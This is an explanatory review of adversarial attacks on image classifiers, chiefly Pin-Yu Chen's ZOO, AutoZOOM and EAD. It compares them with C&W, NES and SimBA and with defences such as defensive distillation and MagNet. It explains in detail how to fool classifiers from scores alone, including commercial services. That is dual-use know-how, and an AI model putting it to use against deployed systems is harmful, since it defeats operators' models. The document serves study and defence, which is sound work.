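# Pin-Yu Chen's adversarial attack research at IBM Research: ZOO, EAD and black-box attacks

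## What did an attacker need to know about an image classifier before 2017?

Pin-Yu Chen is a research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. Since 2017 he and his co-authors have published methods for making image classifiers err by changing their inputs very slightly. Two well-known ones are ZOO (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which needs only the confidence scores that a classifier returns, and EAD (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which tends to concentrate its changes in a few pixels. Both adapt an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, which requires full access to the classifier's internals.

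### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each pixel of a grey image (0 is black, 1 is white) and three for each pixel of a colour image. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which apply a long chain of simple arithmetic steps to these numbers. The constants in those steps, called weights, come from training. The network computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A last step, called softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 4 for bagel, 2 for pretzel and 1 for piano. The exponentials are roughly 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The label is bagel, the class with the highest probability.

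Most experiments in this literature use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains far larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In ImageNet experiments, researchers often attack Inception-v3, a network whose input is 268,203 numbers per image.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they changed a network's predictions with alterations too small to see. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, such as "piano" for an image of a bagel. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do.

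Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute anything about the network. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits an image and gets back the confidence for each class, and each submission counts as one query. In a label-only attack, the attacker gets back only the winning class. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, call these last two settings soft-label and hard-label. Lecture slides by Chen (2021), *Holistic Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning*, illustrate the difference with a bagel, for which the first attacker sees "Bagel (60%), Piano (20%)" and the second sees "Bagel". If a change to the image lowers the bagel score from 60 to 59 per cent, the first attacker can see that it helped, but the second sees no difference until the label changes. The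 attacker with the least access cannot query the target at all and has only some labelled images. Chen and colleagues call this setting "no-box".

### How small is a small change?

Researchers mostly use norms to measure how much an attack changes an image. If an attack changes the pixels of a four-pixel image by 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

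Changing all four pixels by 0.2 instead raises L1 to 0.8 but lowers L2 to 0.4 and L-infinity to 0.2. An attacker who minimises L2 will therefore tend to spread the change across pixels. Nobody has shown that any of these norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and built separate attacks for L2, L-infinity and the number of altered pixels.

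### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Their L2 version, usually called the C&W attack, became the standard that later work had to match. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and t for the class the attacker wants. The attack looks for the x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1,

where

f(x′) = max( M(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zₜ is the logit of the target class, and M is the largest logit among the other classes. The first term of the objective is the squared L2 distortion, and the second is a penalty for failing to fool the model. For the bagel above, with piano as the target, the penalty starts at 4 − 1 = 3, shrinks as the two logits approach each other, and reaches 0 when they are equal.

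The confidence margin κ (kappa) sets how far piano's logit must lead every other logit before the penalty stops falling. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once piano has the highest logit, and the search can then reduce the size of the change. With κ = 20, the penalty keeps falling until piano leads by 20. The larger margin requires more distortion, but the resulting example is more likely to work on another model too.

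The weight c controls how strongly the attack favours success over a small change. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole minimisation for each candidate. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they substitute x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and minimise over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image.

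The choice of logits over probabilities matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. With one penalty built on the probabilities, the gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about ½ at the nearest adversarial example. No single c can balance the two terms over that range, because a value large enough to start the search is about a million times too large by the end.

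The finished attack made the network predict the chosen class for every image the pair tried, across all three datasets. On Inception-v3, the average L2 distortion was 0.32 when any wrong class would do, 0.96 for a class picked at random and 2.22 for the class with the lowest predicted probability. DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack, needed 0.91 when any wrong class would do.

The search relies on gradients. It moves downhill in small steps, and each step depends on how the objective would change if each of the image's numbers changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these gradients in one pass from the output back to the pixels, but it requires the model's weights. The attack also requires the logits, and an online service that reports more than a label reports probabilities instead. Chen and colleagues give these two requirements as the reasons the C&W attack, as written, is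 a white-box attack.

### Two defences

A defender might try to stop gradient-based attacks by removing the gradients they use. Defensive distillation does this, more or less by accident. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and drops the division once the second network is in use. This makes the second network's logits much larger than usual. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L1 norm of 482 for the logits, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits that large, the gradient of the probabilities rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

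Defensive distillation cut the reported success of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5. The C&W attack, which works on the logits, still succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner had already shown, in the short paper *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), that a slightly modified older attack reached its target on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images. The defence made adversarial examples harder to find by one method but did not remove them.

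Adversarial training is a more direct defence. The defender generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the first version was impractical because each example required its own slow optimisation. By 2017, Madry and colleagues had results that Chen and colleagues called promising even against the C&W attack, though the defence required a larger network.

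### Attacking without the weights

Most companies that run a classifier do not publish its weights. Attackers without the weights relied largely on transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks with different numbers of layers or different training images often misclassify the same adversarial examples. An attacker with a good collection of labelled images could therefore train a private network, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and then use them on the target without querying it first.

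Large labelled collections are expensive, though. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the need for one by using the target to label the attacker's images. The attacker starts with a handful of images, for instance ten of each digit, queries the target for their labels, and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then computes the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its output changes fastest around each image. A step of fixed size in that direction gives a new synthetic image. The target labels the new images, and the attacker trains the substitute again on the enlarged set. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 3,200 after five. The substitute needn't be very accurate, but its boundaries between classes must be in about the same places as the target's. Querying with random noise did not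 achieve this.

The authors tested the method on models that three commercial services had trained for them. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19 per cent and Google's 88.94 per cent. The attacks used only the labels the models returned, but any wrong label counted as a success. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow later showed that the target need not be a neural network. Neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type of model they studied except decision trees.

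Choosing which wrong answer the classifier gives is much harder with a substitute model. Chen and colleagues built substitutes for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked them with the C&W attack, using κ = 20, and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The table shows the share of attempts that then succeeded on the original classifiers.

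| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, via substitute | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| C&W, via substitute | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| C&W with the target's weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from researchers with a rival method to present, and they trained each substitute from only 150 starting images. But they also gave it the same architecture as the target, an advantage a real attacker might not have. The 76.1 per cent figure also overstates the method's success, since it required a large shift of 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, they judged a substitute impractical and reported no trial of one. Transfer could still work against large commercial systems, and Chen and colleagues themselves mention that Liu and colleagues had used it to fool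 the image service Clarifai.com in 2016.

Attackers who could see a classifier's scores could also attack it without knowing its weights or training a substitute. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan published such an attack in December 2016, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They began by strongly changing a single pixel chosen at random, and on low-resolution images a few tries were often enough. Their main method is a greedy local search that perturbs a few pixels in each round and keeps the changes that lower the true class's score. They described this as an implicit approximation to the gradient, which is close to the idea behind ZOO. Chen and colleagues do not cite this work in the ZOO paper, and they describe the black-box attacks of their day as a matter of training substitutes. ZOO was therefore not the first attack of this kind, and its claim to novelty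 has to rest on running an attack as strong as C&W's from scores alone, including on a network the size of Inception-v3.

### Who did the IBM work

Chen came to the problem from network security. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Pin-Yu Chen*, and the earlier papers listed on *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage* cover attack and defence in smart grids, communication networks and the Internet of Things. He shares equal credit for ZOO with Huan Zhang of the University of California, Davis, and for EAD with Yash Sharma, then a student at the Cooper Union in New York. Zhang worked on both papers, and Sharma on EAD, as interns at IBM. The notes to an Imbue podcast interview list Carlini and Wagner's paper among those that drew Sharma to the subject. Jinfeng Yi, who co-authored both papers, was at IBM for ZOO and had moved to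 Tencent by the time EAD appeared.

The other regular collaborator was Cho-Jui Hsieh, whose group at Davis included Zhang. The two had co-authored a 2016 paper on zeroth-order optimization, which minimises a function using only its values when its gradients are unavailable. An attacker who can see a classifier's scores but not its weights has the same problem.

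## How can a classifier be attacked through its scores alone, and at what cost?

ZOO (zeroth order optimization) replaces the logits and gradients that the C&W attack needs with quantities an attacker can work out from the scores. Chen and colleagues change only the penalty term in the C&W objective.

### From logits to log-probabilities

For a targeted attack, the new penalty is

f(x′) = max( log P(x′) − log Fₜ(x′), −κ ),

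where Fₜ is the probability that the classifier reports for the target class and P is the highest probability among the other classes. The logarithm is there because a well-trained network usually puts nearly all its probability on one class. In the main ImageNet test of ZOO, Inception-v3 gave a photograph of a bagel 97 per cent for "bagel" and 0.0006 per cent for "grand piano", the target. Doubling the piano's score would change the gap between the raw probabilities by only six millionths. It would lower the logarithmic penalty by 0.69, from a starting value of about 12.

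The logarithm also recovers the differences between logits, because subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the sum that softmax divides by. The difference between the two logits is therefore log P − log Fₜ, and an attacker who sees the probabilities at full precision can compute the C&W penalty exactly. Rounding prevents this. If a service reported only two decimal places, the piano's score would appear as zero, and the attacker could not see small improvements in it.

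### One pixel's gradient for two queries

To estimate how the objective depends on one pixel, ZOO raises that pixel by a small amount h and queries the classifier, then lowers it by h and queries again. The slope is approximately

[ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where f now stands for the whole objective and eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. With h = 0.0001, the value in all the experiments, results of 3.0002 and 3.0006 would give a slope of −2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. The estimate need not be very accurate, since the fast gradient sign method succeeds with only the signs of the gradients. But 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image file. A service that accepts only such files would usually receive two identical images, so ZOO as tested assumes finer control over the input than many real attackers have.

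The bigger difficulty is the number of pixels. Inception-v3 has 268,203 inputs, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO avoids this by repeatedly picking 128 coordinates at random, estimating their slopes with 256 queries, and updating them.

The ADAM optimiser sets how far each coordinate moves. For each coordinate, it keeps running averages of past slopes and of their squares, then divides the average slope by the square root of the average square, so the step size depends little on how steep the slope is. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, but ADAM was usually faster and produced smaller distortions.

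For ImageNet they added three shortcuts:

- **A smaller attack space.** The attacker searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 colour pixels, which is 3,072 numbers, and enlarges it to 299 by 299 by bilinear interpolation before adding it to the image. The photograph itself keeps its full resolution.
- **Stepwise enlargement.** A coarse perturbation may not be able to fool the model. When progress stalls, the attacker enlarges the grid to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128, keeping the perturbation found so far.
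- **Importance sampling.** On the larger grids, the attacker picks coordinates more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed the image most. These tend to lie near the main object.

### How well ZOO worked

The table compares the ADAM version of ZOO with the C&W attack.

| Test | ZOO success | C&W success | ZOO mean L2 | C&W mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 1.48 |
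| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 100% | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 88.9% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.37 |

On the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO nearly matched C&W, an attack with full access to the network, but it was slower. A targeted CIFAR-10 attack took about four minutes, compared with ten seconds for C&W. On ImageNet, ZOO failed on about one image in nine, and its distortion was about three times as large as C&W's. Chen and colleagues stopped each ImageNet attack after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, and stayed on the 32 by 32 grid. They also fixed c at 10 because searching for a better value took too much computation. They expected more iterations to improve both the success rate and the distortion. In their abstract, they describe ZOO as being as effective as C&W,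 which is fair only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

ZOO also did far better than the substitute models, but that baseline was weak. The substitute-model attack reached 40.6 per cent on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method, whereas Papernot and colleagues had reported 75.74 per cent with the same step size, the same number of starting images and a substitute that also copied the target's architecture. They attacked a different network and ran six rounds of augmentation instead of five, which may or may not explain the gap.

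The two attacks were also allowed different numbers of queries. Training a substitute for five rounds from 150 images needs about 4,800 labels, and the substitute can then be used for any number of attacks. ZOO's settings allowed up to 6.9 million queries for a single MNIST digit, although early stopping would have kept the real number well below that. Still, no substitute had reached the chosen class in more than 27 per cent of attempts, so a better-trained one would probably have come closer to ZOO's success rate without matching it.

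The evidence for targeted attacks on ImageNet comes from a single image, the bagel. Chen and colleagues chose it because their untargeted attack on it had failed, and they chose "grand piano" as the target class because the network gave it a very low probability. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and the full run of 20,000 iterations took more than four hours. By the end, "grand piano" had the highest score at just over 0.6 per cent, so the network had almost no confidence in any class.

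They repeated the run with one technique removed at a time. The attack never succeeded without stepwise enlargement. Without importance sampling, it needed about 2,200 more iterations to succeed, or more than half a million extra queries. These effects are large, but one image is not enough to tell how much each technique matters in general.

The cost was prohibitive for an attacker who pays by the query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one of Clarifai's image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). At that rate, the piano attack would have cost about $9,400.

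### AutoZOOM: moving every pixel at once

Chen and a partly new group of co-authors cut this cost sharply the following year. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, stopped estimating slopes pixel by pixel. They draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1 that touches every coordinate at once, and compute

g = b · [ f(x + βu) − f(x) ] / β · u.

Here β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. The attacker shifts the whole perturbation slightly along u, checks whether the objective rises or falls, and uses the result to move along u or against it. Averaging over q directions takes q + 1 queries because every direction uses the same f(x). With q = 1, two queries produce an update for every coordinate.

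The update is crude because, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But a small enough step still lowers the loss, and the next update takes only two more queries.

AutoZOOM also searches for a small perturbation and enlarges it with a "decoder". The decoder is either the bilinear resizer from ZOO or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The "Auto" in AutoZOOM comes from "autoencoder". A decoder trained on natural images was meant to steer the perturbation towards shapes that resemble the target class.

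The attacker uses q = 1 until the first successful attack, then raises q to get better estimates and reduce the distortion. In the ImageNet tests, the benefit levelled off at q = 4.

Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, giving ZOO the same two decoders as AutoZOOM. The table's last column divides the mean number of queries by the number used per iteration. ZOO uses 256 queries per iteration, and AutoZOOM uses 2 before its first success.

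| Attack and decoder | Success | Mean queries to first success | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, resizer | 76% | 2,226,405 | about 8,700 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | about 6,200 |
| AutoZOOM, resizer | 100% | 14,229 | about 7,100 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | about 6,800 |

With the resizer in both attacks, the new estimator alone cut the number of queries by a factor of 156. The number of iterations barely changed, so nearly all the saving came from using 128 times fewer queries per iteration. On MNIST, the cruder steps increased the number of iterations. With comparable settings, AutoZOOM took about 306 iterations and ZOO took 52, which reduced the saving in queries to 22-fold.

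The autoencoder saved AutoZOOM only another 5 per cent of queries on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the mean from 624 queries to 259. However, Tu and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on other images from the same test set, and the ImageNet one on about 9,000 images from the ten classes that served as both originals and targets. An outside attacker might not have such well-matched data. Tu and colleagues recommend the plain resizer for practical robustness tests.

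Shrinking the search space, by contrast, was essential. Without any decoder, AutoZOOM could not succeed on ImageNet within its budget of 200,000 queries.

The comparison may slightly overstate AutoZOOM's advantage. All the attacks worked at the same reduced size, so ZOO apparently ran without the stepwise enlargement that the bagel image had required. For that image, Liu and Chen's *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning* puts the saving at about 83 per cent, or roughly a factor of six.

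AutoZOOM's first successful images were also about three times as distorted as ZOO's by the paper's measure. Tu and colleagues call this L2 distortion per pixel, but its size suggests squared L2, which would make the true ratio nearer 1.8. They also report a 99 per cent saving in queries at equal distortion, but their distortion limit for targeted ImageNet attacks was nearly five times ZOO's average, so this was a weak test of that claim. Their limit for untargeted ImageNet attacks was tighter, at about twice ZOO's average. AutoZOOM needed 4,639 queries for those attacks and ZOO needed 334,902, so most of the saving remains in a fairer test.

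### What the error bound says

Tu and colleagues support the estimator with a theorem. If d is the number of dimensions and ∇f the true gradient, the expected squared error of the averaged estimate is at most

4 · [ b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d² ] · ‖∇f‖²,

plus a term that shrinks with β. When q is small and d is large, the bracket is smallest at b ≈ q, so they set b = q.

At that setting the bracket is close to 1, so the bound is about four times the squared length of the gradient. An attacker who made no queries and guessed a gradient of zero would have an error of exactly that squared length. Even with unlimited directions and the best choice of b, the bound only falls to twice the squared length.

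The bound is loose, but the actual error is still large. For b = q = 1 and a very small β, it is (1 − 1/d) times the squared length of the gradient, slightly less than the error of guessing zero. The theorem therefore helps in choosing b but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Even for choosing b, it matters less than it seems, because ADAM largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. AutoZOOM works by accumulating thousands of poor estimates that each point slightly downhill.

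### The natural evolution strategies attack

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT had already published an attack built on random directions. They posted *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* in December 2017, five months before Tu and colleagues posted AutoZOOM. The attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which samples random points around the current image and shifts towards those with better scores. The samples come in opposite pairs, x + σu and x − σu, where u is Gaussian noise and σ a small constant. To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each u by the difference between its two scores and averages the results, using 50 queries per step in the 2018 version. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its estimated gradient, keeping it within 0.05 of its original value.

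On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, this attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, with a mean of 24,780 queries and, according to the 2018 paper, a median of 11,550. AutoZOOM's mean was lower, at 13,525, but the two means are not directly comparable because the attacks limit different norms and were tested on different images. Ilyas and colleagues declined to compare their attack directly with ZOO, partly because the norms differ. A change of 0.05 in every pixel of an Inception-v3 input has an L2 norm of about 26, far more than ZOO's 3.4 on the bagel image.

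Tu and colleagues describe NES as parallel work because they consider its evolutionary step to fall outside zeroth-order gradient descent, but this distinction is hard to maintain. The 2017 NES paper derives its estimate as a set of finite differences along random directions and then uses it in gradient descent, as AutoZOOM does. AutoZOOM combined this approach with a smaller search space, the two-phase search and the autoencoder. NES succeeded while searching all 268,203 dimensions, so not every attack of this kind needs a smaller space.

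Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns scores for only a few top labels. An attacker who starts from a photograph of skiers gets no score for "dog" to improve, so they started from a photograph of a dog. They changed it step by step to look like the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels throughout. The final image looked like the skiers, but Google's service labelled it a dog.

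### Query counts by 2019

Attacks needed still fewer queries once they used what an attacker can guess about the gradient in advance. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry proved in *Prior Convictions* (2018) that, when queries are few compared with dimensions, the NES estimate is nearly as good as the least-squares estimate from the same queries. Their attack, Bandits, therefore uses outside information, namely that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as do successive steps.

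*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) compared NES and Bandits on untargeted attacks against Inception-v3. NES averaged 1,427 queries and failed on 19.3 per cent of images, while Bandits averaged 887 and failed on 4.2 per cent. The paper's own method took its search directions from the gradients of other networks that the attacker holds, and it needed 462 queries and failed on 1.1 per cent. ZOO had been designed to avoid the need for extra models, but this method used them only to find directions for its queries.

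Such rankings depend heavily on the test. For targeted ImageNet attacks, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that Bandits succeeded 88 per cent of the time with an average of 51,745 queries, much worse than NES or AutoZOOM. But NES failed on 38.5 per cent of images when Yan and colleagues tested it on PNAS-Net, another ImageNet network. *NATTACK* (2019) also found that NES's performance varied between networks, and suggests that less smooth networks make its gradient estimates unstable.

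SimBA, the simplest competitor, estimates no gradients. The attack, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues' *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), picks one colour value of one pixel at random, adds 0.2, and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise, it tries subtracting 0.2. In a targeted ImageNet test, SimBA reached the chosen class on every image, with a mean of 7,899 queries. It was still in use in May 2026, when *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tried to speed it up along with other attacks.

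SimBA also casts doubt on Tu and colleagues' argument that an attack working coordinate by coordinate, as ZOO does, must need an enormous number of queries. SimBA works the same way and needs far fewer. ZOO uses two queries to measure a slope and then takes a very small step, whereas SimBA takes a large step at once and keeps it if it helps. SimBA's images are more distorted as a result, with a mean L2 of 9.53, compared with 3.4 for ZOO's bagel image, although the two were measured on different networks.

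## Does it matter how the change to an image is measured?

EAD, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, is a white-box attack like C&W. Its main difference is that it also counts the L1 norm of the change. Chen and colleagues keep the C&W penalty f and solve

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂², with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1.

The constant β (beta) sets the weight of the L1 norm. With β = 0, this is the C&W objective. The name "elastic net" comes from statistics, where it refers to the same mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties, used to pick out a few useful variables from many.

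### Why an L1 penalty leaves most pixels alone

The squared L2 norm barely penalizes tiny changes. The slope of the penalty for a pixel changed by δ is 2δ, which is close to zero when δ is small, so C&W tends to change any pixel that helps the attack even slightly. The L1 penalty has the same slope, β, however small the change is. An attack with this penalty changes a pixel only if doing so lowers the rest of the objective faster than β, so most pixels stay exactly as they were and the others change more.

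The L1 penalty makes the objective harder to minimise because it has a sharp corner at zero change. A method that follows slopes tends to step back and forth across zero instead of stopping there. Chen and colleagues first tried C&W's procedure, which substitutes tanh for the pixel values and uses ADAM. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distortion only from 22.46 to 22.27. With the algorithm they adopted for EAD, the same increase lowered it from 22.63 to 13.56.

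That algorithm is iterative shrinkage-thresholding. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step on the objective without its L1 term. It then resets any pixel within β of its original value to that value, and moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β, clipping the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if β is 0.001 and two pixels both started at 0.500, a pixel that the gradient step leaves at 0.5004 returns to 0.500, and one left at 0.530 becomes 0.529. The full attack adds momentum and runs 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c.

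The correction does not quite match the stated objective. In the standard algorithm, the threshold is the step size times β, but the optimality proof in the EAD supplement leaves out the step size. When a pixel settles at a changed value, the gradient step pushes it outwards by exactly as much as the correction pulls it back, so the step size times the slope equals β. The stated objective requires the slope itself to equal β, so EAD behaves as if its L1 weight were β divided by the step size. The step size starts at 0.01 and then shrinks, so a β of 0.001 acts like a weight of at least 0.1.

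EAD still works as an attack, but its comparison with the tanh procedure is uneven because the two methods scale β differently. A β of 0.01 in the tanh procedure corresponds to roughly 0.0001 in EAD, where EAD's mean L1 distortion is 20.98 instead of 13.56. When each image is paired with its easiest target class, the two methods have almost the same distortion, at 12.98 and 12.79. Chen and colleagues report no tanh results for β above 0.01, so most of the tanh procedure's apparent failure may come from the difference in scale.

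### What EAD gains and what it gives up

A run of EAD usually produces many images that fool the classifier, and Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing one. The elastic-net rule selects the image with the smallest sum of squared L2 distance and β times L1 distance from the original. The L1 rule selects the one with the smallest L1 distance. At their usual β of 0.001, the elastic-net rule is close to a pure L2 rule, since on MNIST the L1 term contributes about 0.02 to the sum and the squared L2 term about 4.

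The table gives their results for randomly chosen target classes. Every attack in it succeeded on every image.

| Dataset and attack | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C&W | 22.46 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, EAD with elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, EAD with L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD with elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
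| CIFAR-10, EAD with L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 232.2 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, EAD with elastic-net rule | 69.47 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, EAD with L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, EAD's L1 distortion is 70 or 82 per cent lower than C&W's, depending on the decision rule, but its L2 distortion is roughly double and its largest change to any single value is eight to ten times as large. The L1 and L2 norms can also be used to estimate roughly how many values account for most of the change. If an attack changes n values by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm is n. For the ImageNet averages, this gives about 108,000 of the 268,203 values for C&W and about 650 for EAD with the L1 rule.

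Each method does best on the norm it minimises, so these figures do not make EAD the better attack. But EAD also clearly outperformed an iterative version of the fast gradient method adapted to L1, which succeeded in only 77 per cent of ImageNet attempts, with a mean L1 of 526.4.

### Do L1-based examples get past defences more easily?

Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on one protected by defensive distillation. EAD's success rate peaked at 98.6 per cent, with the confidence margin κ at 50, while C&W's peaked at 87.4 per cent, with κ at 40. For each image's hardest target class, the best rates were 87 per cent for EAD and 30.5 per cent for C&W.

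At κ = 40, EAD succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time with lower mean L1 and L2 distortion than C&W, so larger changes do not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues credit the shrinkage step, which removes changes to unimportant pixels, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Their experiment with adversarial training was less impressive. They made 9,000 adversarial examples from 1,000 MNIST training images, added them to the training set and retrained the network. The mean L1 distortion that EAD needed rose from 14.11 to 17.04, but the attack still succeeded every time. They also suggest that EAD and C&W examples complement each other in training, but after training on both, C&W needed an L2 distortion of 2.51, only slightly more than the 2.47 it needed after training on either alone.

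#### The Madry model

Madry and colleagues' lab had released a much stronger MNIST network and invited attacks on it, on the condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They had trained it on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the limit. They made examples that fooled three undefended networks of the same design and tested them on the defended one. The table shows the results for 1,000 test images, with PGD's limit tuned for the highest success and κ = 50 for C&W and EAD.

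| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Mean L2, targeted | Mean L-infinity, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 99.9% | 8.95 | 0.60 |
| PGD without random starts | 75.1% | 99.8% | 7.41 | 0.92 |
| C&W | 92.9% | 99.1% | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| EAD | 98.5% | 99.6% | 7.71 | 1.00 |

EAD outperforms PGD in targeted attacks but only matches it when any wrong class counts as success. C&W, which lacks EAD's L1 term, already achieves most of the targeted gain over PGD.

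The obvious objection is that the network was trained only on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, whereas EAD's reach 1.0, enough to turn a black pixel white. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the size limit as part of what defines robustness, and by that standard the attack does not refute the original claim. Sharma and Chen concede in their supplement that the network should be expected to do poorly against PGD beyond 0.3. They also tried to retrain it with higher limits, but accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.16 per cent at 0.3 to 11.35 per cent at 0.4, about what a classifier would get by always naming the same digit. From 0.5 upwards no defence could succeed, because an attacker could turn every image the same grey.

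They reply that L-infinity is a poor measure of what people see. One strongly changed pixel gives a high L-infinity norm but may be hard to notice, while a change of 0.3 across the whole image is plainly visible as noise. They support this with pictures of digits in which EAD's changes look cleaner than PGD's at a similar L-infinity norm. The point about the norm is sound, but the EAD pictures come from the κ = 10 setting, at which only 39.9 per cent of untargeted and 27.4 per cent of targeted attempts succeeded. Targeted attacks with a 98.5 per cent success rate had more than twice the L2 distortion of targeted attacks at κ = 10. The pictures therefore do not show that the changes in the most successful examples were hard to see, and the argument rests on their own judgement of the images.

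#### MagNet

MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, places a detector and a "reformer" in front of the classifier. The detector rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and the reformer passes the rest through an autoencoder to remove small changes. Lu, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues tested MagNet in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), using untargeted examples made on the undefended classifier by an attacker unaware of the defence. About 90 per cent of EAD's examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 and 52 per cent for C&W.

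Carlini and Wagner had already beaten MagNet, but they designed their attack knowing that the defence used an autoencoder, whereas EAD worked without that information. On MNIST, MagNet was weakest at intermediate values of κ, where the changes were too large for the reformer to undo but too small for the detector to catch.

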